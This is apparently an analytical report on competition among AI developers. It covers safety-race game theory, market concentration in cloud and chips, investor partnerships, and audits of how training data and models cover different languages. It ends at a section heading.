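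AI developers are connected in ways that can lead them to make the same choices. Researchers move between companies and take their habits with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Some companies also own shares in others, as Google does in Anthropic. Many researchers trained at the same universities, read the same papers and share ideas about what counts as good work. Developers also compare their models on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. If customers and investors watch a programming test and no well-known test covers Yoruba, a team that improves its model's Yoruba gets little credit.

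Powell (2023) summarised the theory in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Fierce competition alone can make organisations alike. Where competition is weaker, organisations in a well-structured field may still become alike if they answer to the same regulators, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if a profession sets the standards.

Imitation is more likely to shape how AI companies handle risk than how they teach a model to write code, because success in handling risk is harder to measure. A developer can soon tell whether a new training method raises its model's score in mathematics, so a rival that adopts the method is learning from a good result. Nobody can easily tell whether a month of extra safety testing prevented a disaster. Managers who can't measure success have more reason to look at what a respected competitor does, and they can defend their choice by pointing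 to it.

Powell himself raised several weaknesses in the theory when he imagined how he would review the article today. He asked whether the same mechanisms could also explain why organisations differ, and what happens when the pressures conflict, as when two groups of professionals disagree. It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether companies copied one another or each responded to the same customers, because the result looks the same. Experiments that measure the similarity of different companies' AI models cannot settle this alone. The order of events is more informative, because an imitator acts after the company it copies, and will copy even where its own customers or costs differ.

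### Why both developers rush

Developers may also take the same risk even when all of them would prefer that nobody took it. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend longer testing a new AI model or to rush it out. Each cell of the table shows what developer 1 gets, then what developer 2 gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | Developer 2 tests longer | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
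| **Developer 1 tests longer** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer 2 tests longer, developer 1 gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If developer 2 rushes, developer 1 gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is better either way, and developer 2 is in the same position. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested longer. Both rushing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

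Without an agreement, both developers end up with the bad result, because one that stopped rushing while the other continued would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1. But if both were testing longer, either could gain by rushing, so something would have to be preventing them. With these payoffs, both developers testing longer is therefore better evidence of coordination than both rushing.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

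The table assumes two developers who each choose either to test or to rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for more teams and for degrees of caution. Its model assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins the race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

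The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Teams in this model may risk a disaster even though they care about avoiding one.

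To see why, suppose there are n teams, none of which knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when the two amounts are equal:

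s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
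|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions, so teams have less reason to skip them. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

Greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. With five teams, μ at 1 and no team's capability known, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

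More information can also be dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e at 0.5, a team leading by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Which of these last two situations is worse depends on μ and e, as the table shows.

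Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In the table, going from two teams to five cuts the probability of disaster from 2 to 0.5 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share technology, merge, and agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. Steering research towards methods in which risk-taking gains little would also help. Secrecy reduces the danger in some versions of the model, but the researchers warn that it can also damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

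The model is deliberately simple, and some of its assumptions fit today's industry poorly. It assumes one race with one winner, but Goldstein and Salib found that followers were typically about six months behind the leaders, and a company that comes second in one release can still sell its product and try again. This assumption would be more realistic if AI sped up its own development so much that nobody could catch the leader. Benchmarks also reveal a good deal about rivals' capabilities, so developers are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

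### More rivals without more variety or caution

In Steiner's example, going from four stations to eight does nothing for B's fans, and in most versions of the race, extra teams make a disaster more likely. So although competition policy often treats more companies as an improvement, more AI developers could mean more companies pursuing the same customers with less testing. With enough developers, one eventually serves B's fans, but the race may not be safe by then.

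Merging the developers would end the race between them, but it would also leave one developer making all the decisions. Wildman and Owen distinguish diversity of content, the range of programmes on offer, from diversity of access, the number of independent gatekeepers who decide what reaches the public. One owner could broadcast every type of programme and still be the only person who decides what is broadcast. Similarly, a single AI developer could offer a hundred languages and take every precaution, but people who disagreed with its decisions would have no other developer to turn to.

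Wildman and Owen thought that ordinary merger rules would protect access well enough. US guidelines at the time measured market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, and the government was almost certain to challenge a merger in a market that scored above 1,800. A market needs at least six companies to stay below that figure, and four equal companies would score 2,500. By that standard, three or four frontier developers are too few, though the race model is a reason to hesitate before adding more.

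### What could slow a race

The payoff table assumes that developers choose only once. Real companies release one AI model after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose both developers test longer until one of them rushes, after which both always rush. The developer that rushes first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cooperating is worthwhile if a developer values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

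Tacit coordination works only if developers can see whether their rivals are cutting corners and expect to compete again. A company that believes its next AI model could win the race has little reason to fear retaliation. Visibility can help in a repeated game, but it can hurt in a single race, because knowing that a rival is close behind encourages the leader to skip precautions.

Reputation can discourage carelessness without any response from rivals. A company whose AI model leaks private data may lose customers for years. But reputation depends on people finding out who caused the harm, and a company that has avoided a rare disaster may have been careful or lucky. An accident can also damage trust in the whole industry. Each developer then wants the others to be careful, but bears only part of the damage from its own mistakes.

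Liability changes the payoffs directly. In the table, rushing is always worth 1 more than testing, so an expected penalty above 1 would make both developers test longer, even if they couldn't communicate or watch each other. If rushing creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster, damages would have to exceed 100 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. A developer that could pay only 50 before going bankrupt would face an expected penalty of 0.5 and would still rush. So liability is better at preventing harms that a developer could afford to pay for than at preventing a catastrophe.

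Customers who pay for safety could have the same effect as a penalty. If careful testing brought in more than 1 in extra revenue, both developers would test. A hospital or a bank has good reason to pay for a reliable AI model. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong paper on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that teams would have to be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world. The Armstrong paper leaves out that benefit, since precautions in its model only slow a team down. But a bank pays mainly to avoid errors that would hurt the bank, and it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the same AI model to attack someone else.

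## What market figures show about companies, computing power and investment

Economic theory can't determine the number of AI companies, because it depends on costs and demand that outsiders can only estimate. Economists can count the companies that exist, though, and the number varies greatly between layers of the industry. Dozens of companies develop language models, but a single company designs most of the chips those models run on.

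### More developers and lower prices

The most encouraging figures come from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models available rose from 22 to 453.

A simple count of developers gives a tiny one the same weight as OpenAI, so the OECD also looks at which models offer the best quality for their price. It combines results on common benchmarks into one quality score and compares this with the price of using the model through the cloud. Suppose one model scores 80 and costs $10 for a given amount of text, a second scores 60 and costs $1, and a third scores 55 and costs $2. The first two are on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier. The third isn't,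 because the second is both better and cheaper. In three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight. But a cheap model can be on the frontier while scoring far below the best model, like the $1 model here, so not all eight are necessarily frontier developers in the usual sense.

The OECD estimates that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots do. If an agent needs ten times as many, the task costs twice as much even after an 80 percent price cut.

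Falling prices suggest competition but don't prove it, because the cost of producing an answer has also fallen. A company whose costs fall faster than its prices earns a larger margin. Byrne and de Roos could calculate petrol retailers' margins in Perth by subtracting the wholesale price from the pump price. Outsiders can't do the same for AI, because developers don't publish what each answer costs them.

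### Two ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, which adds up the market shares of the few largest companies. In cloud computing, the three largest had 61 percent of worldwide sales in the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports these figures from Synergy Research Group. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 percent each, SpaceX (which bought xAI in 2026) had 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 each. Twelve others had around 1 percent.

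Economists call the sum of squared market shares, which US merger guidelines rely on, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Squaring gives large companies more weight:

26² + 19² + 16² + 2 × 4² + 3² + 3 × 2² + 12 × 1² = 1,358.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) runs from nearly zero, for a market of very many small companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The cloud market's HHI of 1,358 makes it about as concentrated as a market with seven equal-sized companies (10,000 / 1,358 ≈ 7.4). The threshold for a highly concentrated market is an HHI above 1,800 in the 2023 US merger guidelines, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines.

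The two measures can give quite different impressions. If Microsoft and Google merged their cloud businesses, the three-company ratio would rise only from 61 to 65 percent. But the HHI would rise by 608, to 1,966, and the market would count as highly concentrated.

The OECD cites a higher share for the three largest cloud companies, 74 percent in 2023. Concentration hasn't necessarily fallen since, because the figures may define the market differently. In Synergy's own figures for a year earlier, the three companies had 62 percent, so their combined share has hardly changed, while quarterly sales grew by 55 percent to $168 billion. Sutton's theory of sunk costs would predict roughly this pattern, in which the market grows much larger but concentration stays about the same.

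Neither measure shows companies' motives or whether they have an agreement. Four companies with equal market shares have the same HHI whether they compete or collude to fix prices.

### Nvidia's share, from 90 percent to 34

The OECD's figure for chips is also from 2023, when Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the type of chip most developers use to train AI. Newer estimates vary. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, a broader category of specialised chips, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at about 70 percent. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts its share of the total computing power of AI chips at just over 60 percent,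 counting chips that companies design for themselves.

A chip company's share of spending can depend heavily on how researchers price chips made in-house. Epoch AI values an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, but it has valued Google's chips at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a high-end chip and has a margin of about 75 percent. If Nvidia sold 60 chips at that price and Google made 40 equally powerful ones for $10,000 each, Nvidia would account for 60 percent of the computing power but 82 percent of the spending. Google has begun selling its chips to Anthropic, so Epoch AI plans to take customers' prices into account. That could raise Google's share of spending even if it made no more chips.

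In China, Nvidia had only 34 percent of the market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of the country.

| Market | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, worldwide, August 2026 | Nvidia about 90% | At least 8,100 |
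| AI chips, worldwide, May 2026 | Nvidia about 70% | At least 4,900 |
| Computing power of AI chips, including in-house ones, January 2026 | Nvidia just over 60% | At least 3,600 |
| AI chips for data centres in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | At least 1,940 |
| Cloud computing, worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |

The chip figures are minimums because they leave out smaller companies. All are above 1,800, but the first is more than four times the Chinese figure.

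Competition authorities often define a market by imagining that one company controls everything in it. If that company couldn't profitably raise prices by about 5 percent because buyers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips has fewer alternatives than Google, which designs its own.

The number of chip designers can grow without adding manufacturers. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026, and that TSMC makes the chips for all five big US cloud companies. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC.

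### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chip companies mostly don't disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works from revenue, company filings and analysts' estimates. It counts each chip as a number of Nvidia H100s based on maximum speed, although real performance depends on the task. The data don't include every chip.

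The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them to build models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos or analyse biological data. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, partly because nobody knows exactly how many chips were already running.

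OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total has tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent of the total and both grew at OpenAI's rate, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration. The two companies would have to find the money, and chip factories would have to keep up with demand.

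OpenAI and Anthropic used a fairly small share of the market's computing power in 2025, but their decisions about languages and risk affected everyone who built products on their models.

### What the money is for

Capital expenditure is spending on things meant to last, such as buildings and chips. The OECD cites capital expenditure of $400 billion by the five largest US technology firms in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. That forecast was too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. Those four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

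These budgets determine how much computing power there will be, and executives decide how to use it. About half of Google's computing power goes to its cloud business. The rest goes to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and to other internal uses, such as recommendations. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta was dividing its chips about equally between frontier AI and choosing what people see on services such as Instagram. Later that year, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began to give frontier AI much higher priority. A decision like that can redirect billions of dollars without changing any company's market share.

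All four companies raised their spending plans during 2026:

| Company | Expected 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

The companies announce these plans to investors, so each knows roughly what the others intend. That would make coordination easier, but demand is a simpler explanation for the construction. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". A company with customers waiting can gain by building more data centres whatever its rivals do. A cartel would be more likely to limit construction to keep computing power scarce and expensive.

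Imitation is harder to rule out. Executives may be spending partly because they are afraid of being the only ones who don't. The companies publish their plans within days of one another, so the order of events is little help in showing whether one copied another.

Shareholders can object, as some did in late October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its value, about $500 billion, in one day. It was the company's worst trading day ever. Amazon's shares fell by about 7 percent. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capital expenditure, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

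Spending was only part of the problem. Both companies' earnings and revenue had also missed analysts' forecasts, and growth in Google's search business had slowed. Microsoft was spending heavily too, but it beat the forecasts and its shares rose about 4 percent. The selling became more widespread in November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index that includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5.

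The October losses had no obvious effect on the year's plans. Amazon repeated its forecast of $220 billion on the day its shares fell. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Meta's ordinary shareholders could not force a change even if they agreed on one, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

### Investors who are also suppliers

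*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, is the best public account of these deals. The agency used its legal powers to demand internal documents from five companies. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in it.

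Much of the money that cloud companies invested in AI developers was due to come back to them as payment for computing services. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest investment, and at least $3 billion on Google's. The FTC calls this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that company's computing services. If those services cost $3 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect paid $3 billion for its stake in the developer. It also records $4 billion in sales, which increases its share of the cloud market. One of the cloud companies said its risk was small because it could use the computers itself or rent them to others if the developer failed.

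The investors also got some influence, though the details varied:

- At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions.
- At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.
- Amazon and Google reportedly held shares in Anthropic without voting rights.

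A rule about where a developer releases its models first is a small but direct limit on its independence. The FTC also found that partnerships could replace competition. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to pay twice by developing similar AI themselves. A partnership can instead help create a rival. In other documents, a cloud company, possibly the same one, described its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it learn to develop frontier models.

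Cloud companies also received information about their partners' finances, customers and technology that other companies didn't have. This could make tacit coordination easier, but the FTC's staff didn't report that anyone used the information this way, or judge whether anyone broke the law. They studied only three partnerships, using documents supplied up to September 2024, and blacked out many details before publication. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the staff's report only in part, as did a fellow commissioner.

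Developers have since found more suppliers of computing power. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft as its only cloud provider, signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to control a developer. But these suppliers also compete with the developer, and they learn how much computing power it needs.

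Suppliers sometimes also help finance the purchases. By December 2025, Broadcom had sold Anthropic $10 billion worth of Google's chips and received a second order for $11 billion. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy* reports that Anthropic is putting the chips in data centres it is building with Fluidstack, which is borrowing to pay for construction. Google is backing that debt. As an investor, chip supplier and guarantor, Google therefore has an interest in Anthropic's success, even though its own Gemini models compete with Claude.

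### The same shareholders

Rivals can also be connected through their owners. Index funds buy shares in every large company, so fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard have stakes in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of each of two rivals. If one cuts its prices and gains $100 million in profit while the other loses $150 million, the fund loses $2.5 million overall.

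Some economists think common ownership of this kind weakens competition even if nobody discusses prices. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that it had raised US air fares by 3 to 7 percent. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found instead that the correlation between common ownership and fares came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

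AI companies' behaviour doesn't fit the theory very well. They are spending record amounts on rival data centres, which would be strange if their common shareholders wanted them to compete less. But the funds that hold these shares get some of the money back through their shares in Nvidia, which earns large profits from the chips.

Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google a similar but more direct incentive to compete slightly less hard. If Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic, $100 million of profit that moved from Google to Anthropic would cost Google only $90 million.

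### How long a lead lasts

The strongest evidence against a settled oligopoly is that the leaders change often. A model typically stays on the OECD's price-quality frontier for only a few months, and the changes affect both big technology companies and specialised AI developers. The OECD calculated this using data from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking has also changed quickly. On October 28, 2026, it put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, in first place. On November 18, it ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This competition benefits customers and keeps pressure on all three companies, but they can alternate in first place for years without a fourth company reaching it.

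Open-weight models put competitive pressure on the leading developers, although they are some months behind in quality. The OECD credits them with lowering the cost of entry and making buyers less dependent on a few suppliers. For example, a hospital that can run a good open-weight model itself doesn't have to accept OpenAI's prices or rules.

Training a leading model may also take less computing power than outsiders thought. In *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could do 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the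 equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, so one such training run would have used at most about 3 percent of them.

Many companies could afford 29,000 chips for 100 days, but they would also need to know which algorithms to use, and finding out takes many experiments. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer may therefore be able to pay for the final training run but not for the research that makes it worthwhile. It would then depend on the leaders publishing their methods, or on their researchers leaving and taking the knowledge with them.

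## Audits of training data and languages

Frontier developers rarely publish how much Hausa or Tagalog text they train on. To find out how companies choose text and languages, researchers study the public archives that developers draw on, read the documents released with new models, and test the models in many languages.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a nurse in Manila writes about dengue fever on a clinic's website in Tagalog mixed with English, as people there often do. People the nurse will never meet make a series of choices that determine whether an AI model can learn from the page.

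The first people to choose what training data can include are those who run the web crawl, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl has published the results of its crawls for free since 2008. It gives priority to sites that many other sites link to, which puts a small clinic's site at a disadvantage. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, quotes Common Crawl's main engineer, who said it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web.

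Software then extracts the text from each page and discards menus and advertisements. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures in the archive, and only 58 percent of them yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. If the nurse's advice is a photograph of a poster, the software extracts no text from it.

Next, the corpus builders sort the pages by language, using a program that estimates how likely a page is to be in each language. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a large multilingual corpus built from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders first excluded every document that scored at least 0.65 for English, about 40 percent of the total. The nurse's page might score 0.5 for English, too low for an English corpus, and still contain too much English to pass as Tagalog.

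Mistakes at this step do the most damage to small languages. Suppose the program mislabels one in 10,000 of a billion English pages as Fijian. That adds 100,000 English pages to the Fijian corpus. If only 20,000 real Fijian pages exist, five-sixths of the corpus is English. In 2022, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues audited 205 such corpora and reported that at least 15 had no usable text.

Corpus builders also decide what counts as good writing, and some of their rules suit English better than other languages. Google's C4 corpus kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. The same rule would delete most Thai, which normally has no full stops. Filters can also exclude particular speakers of English. C4 dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms, and in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this removed 42 percent of documents in African American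 English but only 6.2 percent of those in White American English. Such a disparity can arise without anyone intending it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that developers can build their own values into a filter by how they define quality.

Removing duplicates is less controversial. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, cites evidence that deduplication consistently improves AI models and makes them less likely to memorise passages. But it can greatly shrink a small language's corpus if much of the online text in that language repeats the same Bible verses or news agency reports.

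Finally, the developer's own researchers set the mixing weights, which determine how much of each source goes into training. A common method takes each language's share of the corpus, p, raises it to a power α between 0 and 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

weight of language i = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α + …)

If a corpus is 99 percent English and 1 percent Tagalog, setting α to 1 keeps those shares. Setting it to 0.7 raises Tagalog to about 4 percent, and 0.3 raises it to 20 percent. At 0.3, the model trains on each Tagalog page about 20 times as often as it would at 1, and on about a fifth less English. A developer choosing α is therefore deciding how much English performance to risk for the sake of Tagalog, and can do so without telling anybody.

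### One archive, many developers

In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) argues that Common Crawl has become a "foundational building block" for language models, and finds little sign that their developers have thought about the implications. The archive is free, so almost any new developer would start with it. Companies that have never been in contact then inherit the same gaps in their training data.

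Twenty languages supply about 90 percent of Common Crawl's text, as Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues report in *BYOL* (2026). *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) compared the archive with a classification of languages by number of speakers and by use in institutions such as schools and government. Among languages with more than a million speakers, Common Crawl included 46 percent of those with institutional support and 3 percent of those that families pass on to their children without it.

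Some of the missing languages may be in the archive but mislabelled, because the program that labels Common Crawl's pages recognises only about 160 languages. A corpus builder who relies on the labels can't find them. Large developers also run their own crawlers, which may reach pages that Common Crawl misses, though no crawler can collect text that isn't online.

### What developers reveal

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 releases from 17 families of AI models against 24 requirements for describing a model's training. The requirements came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard. For 27 of the releases, the developers published the model's weights but gave limited access to anything else. These releases met about five requirements on average. The other 14, whose developers also published training code and much of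 the information needed to reproduce the data, met about 16.

| Family | Requirements met out of 24, from oldest release to newest |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | 15, 17, 17 |

In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Developers stopped meeting a requirement 38 times and started meeting one 28 times. A total score can rise even when a developer stops meeting a requirement. Llama 3.1, for example, scored higher than Llama 2, mainly because Meta explained more about how it processed the data, but Meta no longer gave an adequate breakdown by language. The first Llama report listed the data sources and the proportion of training data from each, but later reports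 gave only broader descriptions.

Thirty-seven of the 41 releases came with an adequate account of how much data the developer had used, but only two came with an adequate account of which languages the data was in. Even the 14 most open releases failed the language requirement, although a researcher with access to their data could try to identify the languages.

Islam and Zaman warn that a lower score doesn't prove that a company withdrew information or changed its methods. They used ChatGPT for a first pass through the documents and then both checked every result, but the second checker could see the first one's decisions and may have repeated some mistakes. Their sample also leaves out models that can't be downloaded, including the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without an agreement, developers have reason to say less about their data, because rivals can copy good methods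 and copyright owners can sue over the material used.

Even if developers disclosed all the web pages, they would leave out a growing part of what models learn from. Developers license text from publishers and online platforms under contracts that they usually keep confidential. They also use synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes or rewrites for training another. It may never appear on the web, and if the first model writes poor Hausa, the second will learn it. In reinforcement learning, models train on automatically graded tasks, which Goldstein and Salib consider very important. Engineers choose these tasks and their language, and there is no web page for an auditor to find. Developers adequately described how they had acquired their data, including whether they had bought or generated any, for only five of the 27 open-weight releases.

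### Languages listed and languages produced

Researchers can test a finished model without seeing its training data. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested one model from each of five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. No major provider publishes a full list of the languages its models support, so the researchers asked each model which languages it supports, using 20 differently worded English prompts. Across the 20 answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude each listed 187 languages, Llama 183 and Gemini 18. Llama's individual lists ranged from one language to 183.

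The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language on its lists and ran the sentences through a program that identifies languages. Llama's total fell from 183 to 134, and English was the only language that passed in all 20 rounds.

A model's answer about its own abilities is poor evidence of what it can do. Gemini produced by far the shortest lists, yet when asked for long pieces of writing in the languages with the fewest resources, it was the best of the five models at staying in the requested language.

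Mukherjee and colleagues also set the models practical tasks in 203 languages: writing a short story, giving a language lesson, translating, and writing computer code from instructions. The models usually answered more than 94 percent of the time, even where they used the wrong language, translated badly or produced code that didn't work. GPT-5.4 translated best, scoring 45 into English and 35 out of English on a 0-to-100 scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Claude was best at code, and about 86 percent of its programs worked. The researchers tested long pieces of writing in 141 languages, grouped into six classes by how much text and other material exists for each language. All five models did well in the class with the most material and differed most in the two classes with the least.

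A speaker of a rare language may therefore get a confident but wrong answer, with no warning that the model handles the language badly. However, the test used machine-translated prompts, so some failures may be due to badly translated instructions, and identifying the language of a story doesn't show whether the story is any good.

### How much meaning survives

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, who work for the translation company RWS, measured quality more directly in *M-GATE* (2026), testing 53 AI models in 30 languages. They sorted the languages into three tiers of ten by web text, institutional support and digital tools. The top tier includes English, Chinese and Arabic, and the bottom tier includes Tagalog, Kinyarwanda and Fijian.

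Each model translated 100 English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three smaller AI models from different companies judged how much of the original meaning remained. AI judges are often unreliable in languages they know poorly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings and found that researchers tended to trust them too much. Burkert and colleagues reduced this problem by having the judges compare only English with English. The judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional linguists. The method can still miss errors, because mistakes in the two translations may cancel out.

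On a scale from 0 to 1, German averaged 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani averaged 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Squaring that gives 0.74, so differences in web text could statistically account for about three-quarters of the variation between languages.

The researchers also tested whether models could spot grammatical errors that linguists had chosen for their difficulty. Most models did about as well as guessing. Several of the same models did well on ordinary errors, so this result mainly concerns hard cases. But it is a reason not to treat fluent writing as proof that a model has mastered a language.

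### What a sentence costs

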